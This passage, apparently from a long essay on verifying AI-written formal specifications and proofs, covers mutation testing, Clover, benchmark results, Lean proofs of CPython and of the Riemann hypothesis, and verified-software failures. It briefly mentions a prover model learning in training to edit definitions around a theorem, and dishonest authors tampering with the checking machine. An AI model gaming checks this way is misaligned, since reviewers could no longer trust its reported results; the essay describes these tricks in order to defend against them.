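| Change to insertion sort | Result for [3, 1, 2] | Ordered? | Rearrangement? |
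|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting into an empty list returns an empty list | [] | Yes | No |
| The new number replaces the element it should precede | [1, 3] | Yes | No |
| Two copies of the new number replace that element | [1, 1, 3] | Yes | No |
| The new number always goes at the front | [3, 1, 2] | No | Yes |
| "At least as large" becomes "no larger" | [3, 2, 1] | No | Yes |
| "At least as large" becomes "larger" | [1, 2, 3] | Yes | Yes |

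If the specification is only "the output is ordered", the first three mutants survive, because their output is ordered for every input. Adding the rearrangement clause rules out all three. The ordering clause is still needed to rule out the fourth and fifth mutants, which return rearrangements.

The third mutant would also survive the weakened specification that requires an ordered list of the right length containing only numbers from the input. A reviewer who saw [1, 1, 3] would immediately know what was missing.

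The last mutant survives the full specification because it only changes where the program puts a number relative to equal numbers, which never affects the result. Mutants like this one are the main drawback of the method, since somebody has to work out that they are harmless.

In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied the method to 794 Dafny programs and generated 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification caught 82% of its mutants, excluding invalid ones and those on which the verifier timed out. They spent eight hours examining 284 surviving mutants from 24 files. Of these, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, 77 revealed real weaknesses, and 50 were inconclusive. The 77 came from just five weak specifications. One of these, for a function that inserts a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain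 the new value.

A high mutation score can be misleading, because verification can fail for reasons unrelated to the specification. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java method that swaps upper and lower case. An empty specification, which every program satisfies, still "caught" 9% of the mutants, because the verifier couldn't complete a routine check on the altered code. An exact specification scored only 94%, because two of the 33 mutants behaved like the original.

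A tester can use wrong programs that already exist instead of creating mutants. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,403 programs from programming contests, with up to one correct and two incorrect solutions per problem. The mistakes in the incorrect solutions may be more realistic than mechanical changes, but they are available only for problems that many people have tried to solve.

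Mutation testing can't find a requirement that is missing from both the program and the specification. If a login program should lock an account after five wrong passwords, but the AI left that rule out of both, small changes to the program are unlikely to reveal the omission.

### Changing the specification instead

*IronSpec* also changes the specification while keeping the program fixed. Suppose a login specification requires the program to admit a user if the password is right. The tool might make this stricter by changing "if" to "if and only if". If the proof still succeeds, the program does more than the original specification required, and a person should ask whether the stricter version was intended. For preconditions, the tool looks for looser versions that still work, since the original may needlessly exclude valid inputs.

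Most changes are useless, so the tool discards those that don't make the specification stricter and those that make it vacuous. It then reruns the full proof for each remaining version. For part of the QBFT specification, this took 162 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers.

Goldweber and colleagues found ten bugs in six verified systems, two of them this way. One was in a file server's specification, which allowed a server that always returns an error. The developers already knew about this bug.

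Of the 61 changed specifications that survived, the researchers classified 13 as false alarms. All 13 were among the 25 from real systems, so about half of the warnings there were false. The other 36 came from small examples with known bugs, so the overall rate understates the false-alarm rate for real systems.

The method can also miss a very simple bug in a specification. It found nothing wrong with the specification "the output is ordered" for a correct sorting program. The researchers explain that the program contained extra statements about its loops, which made the proof fail when the specification changed.

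A dishonest author can defeat the test more directly. If the login program admits anyone who enters a secret phrase, it doesn't satisfy the "if and only if" version, so the proof fails and the tool discards that version without warning anyone. Mutating the program would still reveal the weakness, because a mutant that admits everyone would satisfy the original specification and survive. A specification from an untrusted author therefore needs mutation testing too.

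### Translating it back or writing it twice

Another approach is to have an AI model translate the specification back into plain language and compare the result with the original request. This is quick and can expose a specification for the wrong task, but it is much worse at revealing omissions. A reader could easily approve "Returns a list in non-decreasing order" as a description of sorting, even though it doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

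It is stricter to have a second author write another specification from the request alone, then try to prove the two equivalent. Call them A and B. They are equivalent if, for every input x and output y,

A accepts (x, y) exactly when B accepts (x, y).

If A lacks the rearrangement clause and B includes it, this is false, because A accepts the output [] for the input [3, 1, 2] and B rejects it.

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that tried both methods with GPT-4 on 60 textbook-sized Dafny programs. Each program came with a formal specification and an English comment. Dafny checked the program against the specification. In each of five further checks, GPT-4 reconstructed one of the three parts from another, and the system compared the reconstruction with the original. The three parts had to pass all six checks.

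With ten attempts per check, the system accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and rejected all 240 faulty variants. Some checks worked much better than others. When the researchers weakened only the specification, translating it back into English exposed the problem in just 13 of 60 cases, because GPT-4 often failed to detect missing information when comparing two descriptions. The same check caught 24 with a single attempt, and allowing ten lowered that number because a bad specification passed if any one attempt succeeded.

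Rewriting the specification from the comment and proving the two versions equivalent exposed all 60 weakened specifications. It also wrongly rejected 7 of the 60 correct ones, mostly because GPT-4 made Dafny syntax errors. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) warns more generally that a successful equivalence proof is reliable evidence, but a failed one may only mean that the proof was too hard for the tool. It recommends using test cases as well.

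The *Clover* experiment was an easy test because every comment had to determine a single correct output for each input. Real requests are rarely so precise. Equivalence also means little if one author has copied the other, as Philipp's agents did with their Isabelle specifications, because a wrong idea in the original would normally reappear in the copy. Those copies were compared with the originals through reviews and tests, without a proof.

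### How AI-written specifications score

Recent benchmarks measure separately whether a specification is too strict or too loose, but they define "complete" differently. Agarwal and colleagues use it for a specification that accepts everything it should, while *CodeSpecBench* (2026) uses it for one that rejects everything it should. Both count a specification as successful only if it meets both conditions.

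Agarwal and colleagues gave AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked for specifications in Verus. They could use unusually good test cases, because competitors on the site try to break one another's programs with difficult inputs. The results for the three strongest models were:

| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
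| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

A benchmark without the second kind of test would have overstated GPT-5.3 Codex's success rate by almost 19 percentage points. The agents had sample tests of what to accept but none of what to reject, which may explain part of the gap. The three open-weight models in the study scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, often failing because their specifications didn't compile. All these models are now several generations old, so current ones may do much better.

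Understanding a problem wasn't enough to specify it correctly. GPT-5.3 Codex had solved 153 problems in Python out of the 187 that it specified wrongly and for which the researchers had ordinary programming results to compare. The model also judged its own work poorly, approving 49 of the 191 specifications it was shown that had failed a test.

Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 Java specifications that had already passed a verifier, most written by language models and the rest by two older tools. Nearly 23% had no postcondition, so they placed no constraint on the result. Only 35.6% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. These figures include specifications from some very old models. In a check of 100 specifications, the automatic verdict matched the judgement of two human raters for 67. The scores are therefore useful for comparing methods, but not enough to decide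 whether to trust an individual specification.

This method has a more serious problem when an AI system writes everything. Misu and colleagues obtained the correct outputs by running a reference program, which works when that program is known to be right. If the AI wrote the reference program, a specification that reproduces the program's bugs gets a high score.

### Testing a model of Python against Python

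An existing system is a better reference when people already depend on its behaviour. Python has no precise written definition, so the practical standard is the behaviour of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents running Opus 5.5 translate parts of CPython into Lean. By 9 November the result had 613,318 lines.

For each function, an agent writes a Lean copy that follows the original line by line. It then runs both on at least 50,000 difficult inputs, and any disagreement counts as an error in the copy. Next, it states something that should always be true of the function and proves it true or false. A second agent that didn't do the work reviews the result and tries to find flaws in it. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, and about 16% of CPython was complete.

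The first attempt produced many worthless theorems. One was that any number a certain function returns is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes. In the first review, fewer than half of the functions passed. The AI reviewers now check whether a broken version of the function could satisfy each theorem, which is mutation testing. For one file with 142 functions, the number accepted rose from 0 to 135 over five reviews. Sometimes the number fell because a reviewer found that an accepted theorem was wrong about real Python, and everything that relied on it had to be removed.

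If the 50,000 inputs were a random sample and the two versions agreed on all of them, we could be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about one input in 17,000. But the agents choose difficult inputs instead of sampling at random, so the tests don't support a precise error rate. Difficult inputs probably reveal more mistakes than random ones would, but the tests could easily miss an error that affects one value in a billion.

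Some errors don't involve ordinary inputs. In the Lean copy of Python's fast JSON encoder, requests for memory always succeed, which led to a valid proof of a claim that is false for the real encoder. Andrews and Zhang found several errors of this kind by also testing the accepted theorems against real Python.

Agreement with CPython can't show that CPython is right, because a faithful copy has the same bugs. Attempts to prove general statements revealed these bugs and led to 418 bug reports. Most are minor, but about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. But to call something a bug, the agents needed an idea of what Python should do that didn't come from the code.

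### Where does the other version come from?

Every test in this section compares the specification with another expression of what people want, such as an example, a program, a comment or a second specification. If the same AI system supplies both, they can agree and still be wrong, because no consistency check can show which task somebody had in mind. *Clover* didn't test variants in which the program, the specification and the comment had all changed to match, because the result would usually be a correct program for a different task.

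Lahiri (2024) notes in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches the user's intent, because the intent is informal. Bastounis and colleagues proved a related limit on the faithful translation of mathematical texts. In practice, the tests are most useful when one side of the comparison comes from a source that the AI doesn't control. For Codeforces problems, that source is the judges and competitors, and for the Lean model of Python, it is CPython. For a new program, the only such source may be the person who asked for it.

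Even sorting depends on that person. Suppose a shop asks for a sorted list of the customer numbers in its order book so it can send each customer one letter. The rearrangement clause requires a customer who ordered three times to appear three times in the list. The specification could pass every test here, and the program could be correctly proved to meet it, but the shop would still send that customer three letters.

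## What must a person still read?

Nobody will read a proof of 17 million lines, but somebody still has to decide whether it proves the right thing. On 12 November 2026, eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, Kevin Buzzard listed on Xena four questions that people should ask about a Lean development before they believe it, particularly if an AI produced it:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal claim?
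2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Could the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

A person must still read the formal statement to judge whether it matches the claim. Software can check whether the code compiles and determine what it proves. It can also guard against kernel bugs, but only as well as the available checkers allow.

Even compiling the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. The sandbox quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claims about the proof before seeing it compile, so Anthropic provided access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where the proof compiled. This is fine if the author is honest, but a more suspicious recipient would want a computer that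 the author doesn't control.

### Keeping the statement apart from the proof

In everyday work, Lean users rely on the blue check marks that the editor shows next to finished theorems. The Lean Language Reference warns that these marks appear even if the theorem depends on an earlier one whose proof is unfinished. A reader can find the gap in the theorem's list of axioms, which should contain only Lean's three standard ones. In a 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute wrote that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

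The list of axioms a theorem uses can also change when its written proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on a small personal website, shows a one-line theorem about even numbers that uses two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in Lean 4.36.0. Lean looks up a routine fact automatically, and the newer version finds a different proof of it. The extra axiom is standard, so the change is harmless, but anyone comparing a list with a published one needs to know which version of Lean produced each.

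A dishonest author can get around the axiom list, for example by changing how Lean interprets the statement or by taking over the computer while it compiles the proof. A tool called comparator is meant to guard against such authors. The recipient, or someone they trust, keeps a separate copy of the statement in a "challenge" file. For sorting, this file would contain the program, the definitions of "ordered" and "rearrangement", and the theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof. The author supplies a "solution" file with the full proof. According to the documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user also lists the theorems to compare and the axioms to permit.

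Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the result. Then, out of reach of the author's code, it confirms that the theorem and the definitions behind it match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. This would defeat the trick LongCat-Flash-Prover learned in training of leaving the theorem alone and editing the definitions around it. But comparator can't correct a bad challenge. If the recipient forgets the rearrangement clause, comparator will approve a program that always returns the empty list.

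The Lean Language Reference calls this method the gold standard and lists its remaining assumptions: Lean's logic is sound, comparator and its sandbox work, no single bug affects all the checkers, and the challenge means what people think it means.

### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026). Levent Alpöge's proof, found with Claude, came without a paper for experts to read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

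The statement, by contrast, is tiny. Mathlib's definition takes two lines and concerns every complex number s for which

- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s ≠ 1.

Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis states that every zero s of ζ that meets two conditions has real part ½. The first condition, that s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which the hypothesis doesn't cover. It uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers include 0. The second condition, s ≠ 1, is there because ζ is infinite at 1, but a function in Lean must return an ordinary value everywhere. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted this definition, so people who trust Mathlib had nothing new to read.

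The rest was mostly a matter of computing time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these checks on 20 November, the day of the release:

| Check | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|
| All 175,187 files compile | 16:43 |
| The official kernel accepts every compiled file again | 18:17 |
| Nanoda accepts the exported proof | 19:05 |
| Con-leche accepts the exported proof and confirms that its statements match the challenge | 21:19 |
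| Lean4lean accepts every compiled file | 21:55 |

The exported proof is 62 GB. Nanoda took 28 minutes to check it on 80 threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported file, so they knew they were all discussing the same proof. Community members had also written their own file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two separately written tools, comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the one in that file. Sutherland had also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, which rules out a doctored definition of ζ.

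A summary that only said "several checkers accepted the proof" would omit some details in these records. Alpöge's code uses Lean 4.33.1, and according to Trail of Bits that version still had the bug behind its fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That exploit adds an extra axiom, and Alpöge's theorems use only the three standard ones, so they don't rely on it. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 gave no verdict because they couldn't handle one of the data types in the proof. The con-leche run in the table used a newer version. Lean4lean didn't finish checking five files at first, but accepted them when Sutherland let it run longer.

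The certification covers only the Riemann hypothesis itself, as Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) pointed out on 26 November. Alpöge's code also proves four other statements, including the generalised hypothesis. A file in Alpöge's own project defines these four, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. All the checkers in the table accepted them too, and con-leche matched them to the challenge, but somebody still had to read the definitions because experts had not vetted them in advance.

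The generalised hypothesis is that every zero of a Dirichlet L-function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½. These functions are relatives of ζ that give each term in its sum a weight. The range must exclude 0 because some of them have zeros with real part exactly 0, which would make the claim false. The name can mislead because mathematicians also use it for larger families of functions, and Sutherland notes that this proof covers only Dirichlet's. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to an explanation of why each of the five theorems expresses the intended claim. Establishing this took some care, but the challenge file imports only Mathlib, so there were few new definitions to read.

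On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein ran comparator in its paranoid mode, and all six kernels accepted the new proof after five hours. A person still had to read the same material to trust the result, because the statements were identical.

### What sets the reading load?

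A definition usually relies on other definitions, which rely on others in turn. To know what a statement means, a reader has to follow these definitions down to ones that somebody trustworthy has already vetted. The amount to read is the total length of the definitions above that point and any assumptions, regardless of how long the proof is.

| Statement | Length of the machine-checked proof | Unvetted lines that fix its meaning |
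|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines, later 76,000 | None |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Not comparable | About 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture | No proof | Over 10,000 |
| Security of Signal's code | About 6.5 million lines | About 26,000 |

The file that states the classification of finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard counts about 5,600 of them as crucial because they contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit none of the general families. The Hodge conjecture needs even more reading because Mathlib doesn't yet define several of the objects in its statement. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so there is no proof to suggest that the definitions are right.

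*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. The 26,000 lines include a formal description of the processor's instructions as well as the specifications. They are only 0.4% as long as the proof, but at an assumed pace of one minute per line, reading them would take about 433 hours, or almost eleven working weeks. The classification would take about 93 hours.

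A good library reduces how much people must read. Once experts have vetted a definition for Mathlib, later readers don't need to check it again. An AI-written library saves no reading until somebody has vetted it. Software benefits less than mathematics because most programs need their own specifications, although a description of a processor can be reused for other programs that run on it.

### What security evaluators require

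Security agencies had rules for reading machine-checked proofs before AI could write them. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, a developer can submit formal proofs to a separate evaluator. *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria Evaluations* (2021), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the public research institute Inria, sets out what the developer and the evaluator must each do. ANSSI and Inria wanted to make these proofs easier to read and evaluate, according to a workshop talk, *The use of Coq for Common Criteria Evaluations* (2020).

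Developers must name the version of Coq and every library they use. They may not leave proofs unfinished, turn off any of the kernel's checks, or use logical axioms from outside Coq's standard library. Evaluators must check the version against the public list of critical bugs and recheck the compiled files with coqchk. The coqchk rule would have stopped the Rocq exploit that hides an unsafe setting from Print Assumptions. The bug list is less help while a bug is still undiscovered, as the error in Rocq's termination check was for several versions.

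Many of the other rules are meant to make the statement readable. Developers must add parentheses where the meaning might be unclear, prefer ordinary characters to unusual symbols, and avoid reusing standard names. If a developer defines a new kind of list and calls it "list", an evaluator may assume it is the standard one.

Two rules deal with theorems that are true only because nothing satisfies their conditions. Developers must show that each new data type has at least one member. ANSSI and Inria give the example of a binary tree in which every node needs two smaller trees. No such tree can be completed, so any claim about "all trees" of this type is true. Developers must also supply a model, however simple, in which all their hypotheses hold at the same time.

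The example for this rule is a system of permissions. One hypothesis is that if neither of two permissions allows an action, then merging them doesn't allow it either. ANSSI and Inria represent permissions and actions by whole numbers, let permission c allow action a when c ≥ a, and merge two permissions by taking the larger. They then need to prove that

if c₁ < a and c₂ < a, then max(c₁, c₂) < a.

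The document instead states that if a < c₁ and a < c₂, then a < max(c₁, c₂). This is also true, but it doesn't match the hypothesis. The mistake is harmless, because the correct version is just as easy to prove and Coq would require it. Still, the mistake appears in a revised edition that corrected typographical errors, and the document is about writing specifications carefully.

The French rules from ANSSI and Inria assume a developer who wants to convince the evaluator and can answer questions, so they concentrate on clarity and honest mistakes. The Lean Language Reference also covers authors who want to deceive the reader, and recommends comparator whenever this is possible. AI-written proofs need both approaches, because an AI system can easily follow style rules and the evaluator shouldn't have to assume that it is honest.

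Rules can also control what the developer leaves out. ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that the 2022 version of the Common Criteria requires a formal model of a product's entire security functionality. This gives people more to read, but it stops a developer from modelling only the convenient parts.

### A reviewer's list

These rules, together with the Riemann checks, suggest what a reviewer should establish about a machine-written proof:

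| Item | What to establish |
|---|---|
| Statement and definitions | What the statement depends on, who has vetted it, and which wrong programs or trivial cases it would allow |
| Assumptions | Whether each one is true in the cases people care about, with an example that satisfies them all |
| Axioms and bypasses | Whether the proof uses non-standard axioms, skipped steps, disabled checks or results from compiled code |
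| Checkers | Their exact versions, the known bugs in those versions, and whether each accepted, rejected or gave no verdict |
| Independence | Who wrote the statement, the proof and the checkers, who ran the checks, and on whose computers |

A trust manifest can supply much of this information, but the reviewer has to confirm it. Software can do most of the confirming for axioms and checkers. The versions have to be current as well as known, as de Moura stressed after the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

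The independence of a proof's checks is easy to overestimate. In the Riemann case, Claude helped find the proof and had written con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code to run their checks. This overlap would be worrying without other evidence, but Chris Bailey had written nanoda, many other people had compiled the code, and experts had vetted the statement before the proof existed. The vetting matters most, because no second checker can make up for a statement written to suit the proof.

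### How reliably do people notice a wrong specification?

There seems to be little experimental evidence on this, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The 14% error rate in *Formal Conjectures* remained after expert review, so it doesn't show what share of errors the reviewers caught. People used miniF2F for years before anyone reported how widespread its discrepancies were, but most of them were running the benchmark and may never have compared the two versions.

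People also misdescribe their own results. Artificial Wasteland asked Buzzard's questions about the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The site's author was well placed to know what the files proved, though the site is too small to show how common such errors are.

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) gives a more encouraging example. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that finds and frees memory no longer in use. To save time, it often collects only the newer objects. The original proof assumed that older objects never point to newer ones, which was true as long as programs couldn't change objects after creating them. A new version allowed changes, so the collector had to record pointers from older to newer objects, and the proof needed the weaker assumption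 that every such pointer is recorded.

OpenAI's Codex proposed the new assumption and helped repair the proof, while Wang reviewed changes to the specification. Rocq accepted the main theorem. An audit later found that the path from the C program's specification to the theorem still required the old assumption. The proof was valid, but the old assumption excluded exactly the programs that the new version was meant to support. The audit found the problem by following each assumption through the whole development, and someone who read only the final theorem would probably have missed it.

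A reviewer with a specific task, such as tracing an assumption or finding a wrong program that the specification allows, seems more likely to find an error than one who only asks whether the statement looks right. This fits the experience with Philipp's checkers, where reviewers who tried to construct counterexamples kept finding mistakes. But the evidence is anecdotal and comes from only a few projects.

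### Does a proof need readers?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that people believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read its proof, criticised it, simplified it and used its ideas, not because a proof exists. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so few people would give them this attention, and De Millo and colleagues concluded that formal verification couldn't earn the same trust. A post on Lipton's blog, *the future of mathematics* (2020), noted that the argument had been reversed, since people now asked whether mathematics should become more like programming.

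In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the old argument to the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. One of their objections is that a formal proof can use the wrong definitions. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed another hundred years of counterexamples and debate to settle which solids the formula covers.

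The example of Euler's formula is a good argument for reading definitions, and Buzzard makes the same point with his first question, but it is a weaker argument against proof checkers. If somebody had stated the formula in Lean for all solids, including picture frames, the statement would have been false and Lean would have rejected any attempted proof. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report *FAILED*", but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that this is wrong.

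They also object that trust in a checker depends on trust in its compiler, the operating system and so on. This is true, but they understate how much the extra checkers help. They attribute nanoda's failure on the Collatz proof to "shared architectural blind spots", whereas de Moura found two unrelated bugs. They warn that one false theorem in a shared library could support any number of false results, but a repaired checker can recheck the whole library, and the Riemann checks covered everything from Mathlib that the proof used. A wrong definition is a more lasting danger because every checker will accept it.

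In the 2020 post, Lipton's co-author Ken Regan suggested that a bug in Lean would be easier to catch than an error in an ordinary proof, because the bug would probably recur. That is reasonable for bugs that ordinary proofs trigger, but not for bugs that only a specially constructed proof would trigger.

DeMillo and Lipton's strongest objection is that people learn from an unreadable proof only that a theorem is true. Mathematicians also want to know why it is true and to find methods they can use elsewhere. The Riemann proof supports this objection. Rubinstein has used AI models to write a 265-page guide to the proof, but the draft of 22 November still rests on thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a more moderate case in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a Proofs and Prompts essay. He believes results that Lean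 has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says Lean automates the sceptic's job of challenging each step, but mathematicians gain understanding by doing the challenging themselves.

That is a reason to keep studying proofs, but it doesn't show that human readers are better than Lean at detecting errors. The day Alpöge released the Lean proof, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the manuscript. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had found problems in it, and Vakil added a note saying so. Conrad may already have known about some of them, but the episode shows how slowly people read a proof of that length.

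The Riemann certification also depended on people, who had argued over definitions in Mathlib, written rival checkers, looked for bugs in them, and compared results in public. The social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described still took place, but people examined the statement and the tools instead of each step of the proof.

For software, the complaint that a proof gives no insight matters less. People who rely on an encryption library mostly want it to be secure, and can do without the ideas in the proof. But they need a specification that others have questioned, and one that an AI wrote last week for a single product won't have had the scrutiny that Mathlib's definitions receive. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and defend its definitions against questions from the audience. Security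 experts could question an encryption library's specification in a similar way before it is frozen.

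## How much does a proof say about the safety of a running system?

Even a specification that experts have questioned and approved describes a mathematical object, while the people who rely on it use a physical machine. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that computer scientists were confusing the two. A program on paper, together with rules for what each instruction does, is an abstract structure, and theorems about it can be as certain as any in mathematics. A program running on a computer is a series of physical events, and claims about those events are predictions that observations can support but not prove. For example, a failing memory chip can put a sorted list out of order even though the theorem about sorting is still true.

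Fetzer's article drew angry letters from verification researchers, who objected that they had never claimed certainty about hardware. Fetzer was right that a proof cannot make a physical system's behavior certain, but neither can the calculations behind a bridge. A more useful question is which physical assumptions a proof needs and how well people have tested them.

Researchers can also weaken those assumptions. Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026) describe LAPSE, a framework for proofs about compiled programs. Its formal model of the processor can malfunction, so a proof has to cover runs with faults as well as normal ones. Somebody still has to choose which faults to include, and that choice is a claim about how real chips can fail.

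### Where verified software has failed

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a study of three distributed systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, whose developers had proved that groups of computers would keep their data consistent. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the file system, where the real system behaved differently from the model. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools, one of which reported success after its prover had crashed. Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool to test these boundaries, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

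The seL4 microkernel's developers publish a list of what their proofs assume. The hardware has to behave as its manual describes, and the start-up code, the hand-written assembly code and the code that manages the processor's caches have to be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must be switched off or trusted. The proofs don't cover information that leaks through timing. The original proof also assumed a correct C compiler, but later work removed this assumption for some processors by proving that the compiled kernel matches the C code.

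The hardware assumption failed in 2018, when researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many processors read memory the hardware was supposed to protect. No seL4 proof was wrong, but the developers had to add a defence for affected x86 chips.

Cryptographic libraries have had similar problems. Nadim Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) examines libcrux and hpke-rs, two Rust libraries promoted as formally verified. In libcrux, the fallback code for a missing processor instruction was wrong, so some Arm machines computed wrong results. The code's correctness was an assumption of the model. In hpke-rs, a message counter could overflow and restart, and the library would then encrypt two messages with a number that must be used only once. The specification was at fault because it didn't cover the counter.

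An AI agent's attempt to verify a C implementation of the hash function SHA-256 failed on both its specifications and its hidden assumptions before anyone had run the program. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) reports that the agent wrote specifications for all 25 functions but proofs for only 11, though all six of its files compiled without errors. Two of the specifications allowed a caller to pass a null pointer yet promised that a complete data object would exist at that address afterwards, which is impossible. The finished proofs also depended on an unproved helper lemma in an installed library.

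Verification also finds bugs that testing has missed. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes one in a Rust version of SHA-3, a hash function whose output can be read over several calls. If one call ended partway through an eight-byte block, the next wrote the rest of that block and then overwrote it with the blocks that should have followed. Programs that read all the output at once never triggered the bug, but two new encryption and signature schemes read it in pieces. The AI agent couldn't complete the proof for this case, so it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix.

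A proof helps users most directly when it is about the code they already run. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that verified an existing Rust implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher against its published standard without changing the executable code.

### A crash in lean-zip

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that for any data shorter than one gigabyte,

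decompress(compress(data)) = data.

Two functions that return the data unchanged would also satisfy this property, but the agents proved further theorems about the compression format.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the test. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't see that the code was verified and give up, then asked it to find vulnerabilities. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. After more than 105 million runs, it had found two bugs.

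The first was in the code that reads ZIP archives. An archive records the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking that size against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive that listed several exabytes of contents crashed the program. The developers had proved nothing about this part of lean-zip, so the specification was incomplete.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, which the verified program relies on, as does every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. On a 64-bit machine, numbers wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so if n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum was 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into them. A fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan wrote.

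The same unchecked number in the archive could trigger both bugs. If someone had specified and proved that the parser rejects sizes larger than the archive itself, neither attack would have worked through lean-zip, but the runtime bug would still have threatened other programs.

Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. Gopinathan calls this the remarkable result and compares it with 2011 tests of C compilers, which found bugs in the unverified front end of the CompCert compiler but none in its verified optimisations. The lean-zip result is good news, but it is weaker evidence for the value of the theorems than it seems, because the fuzzers mostly looked for crashes and memory errors, which Lean prevents in ordinary code even without proofs. The fuzzers would have been much less likely to detect decompression that returned the wrong file.

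### No crashes on any input under 64 MB

Anthropic and Theorem avoided some of these gaps in their October 2026 project by proving facts about compiled programs instead of source code. They started from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to a library and fails if something goes wrong. Anthropic describes the method as turning tests into proofs. The resulting theorem covers every input, including those nobody has tried.

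EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 entry points in 123 libraries within a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. Each proof covers far more inputs than the lean-zip test did, since there are 4.3 billion inputs of exactly four bytes alone, about forty times the total number of runs in that test.

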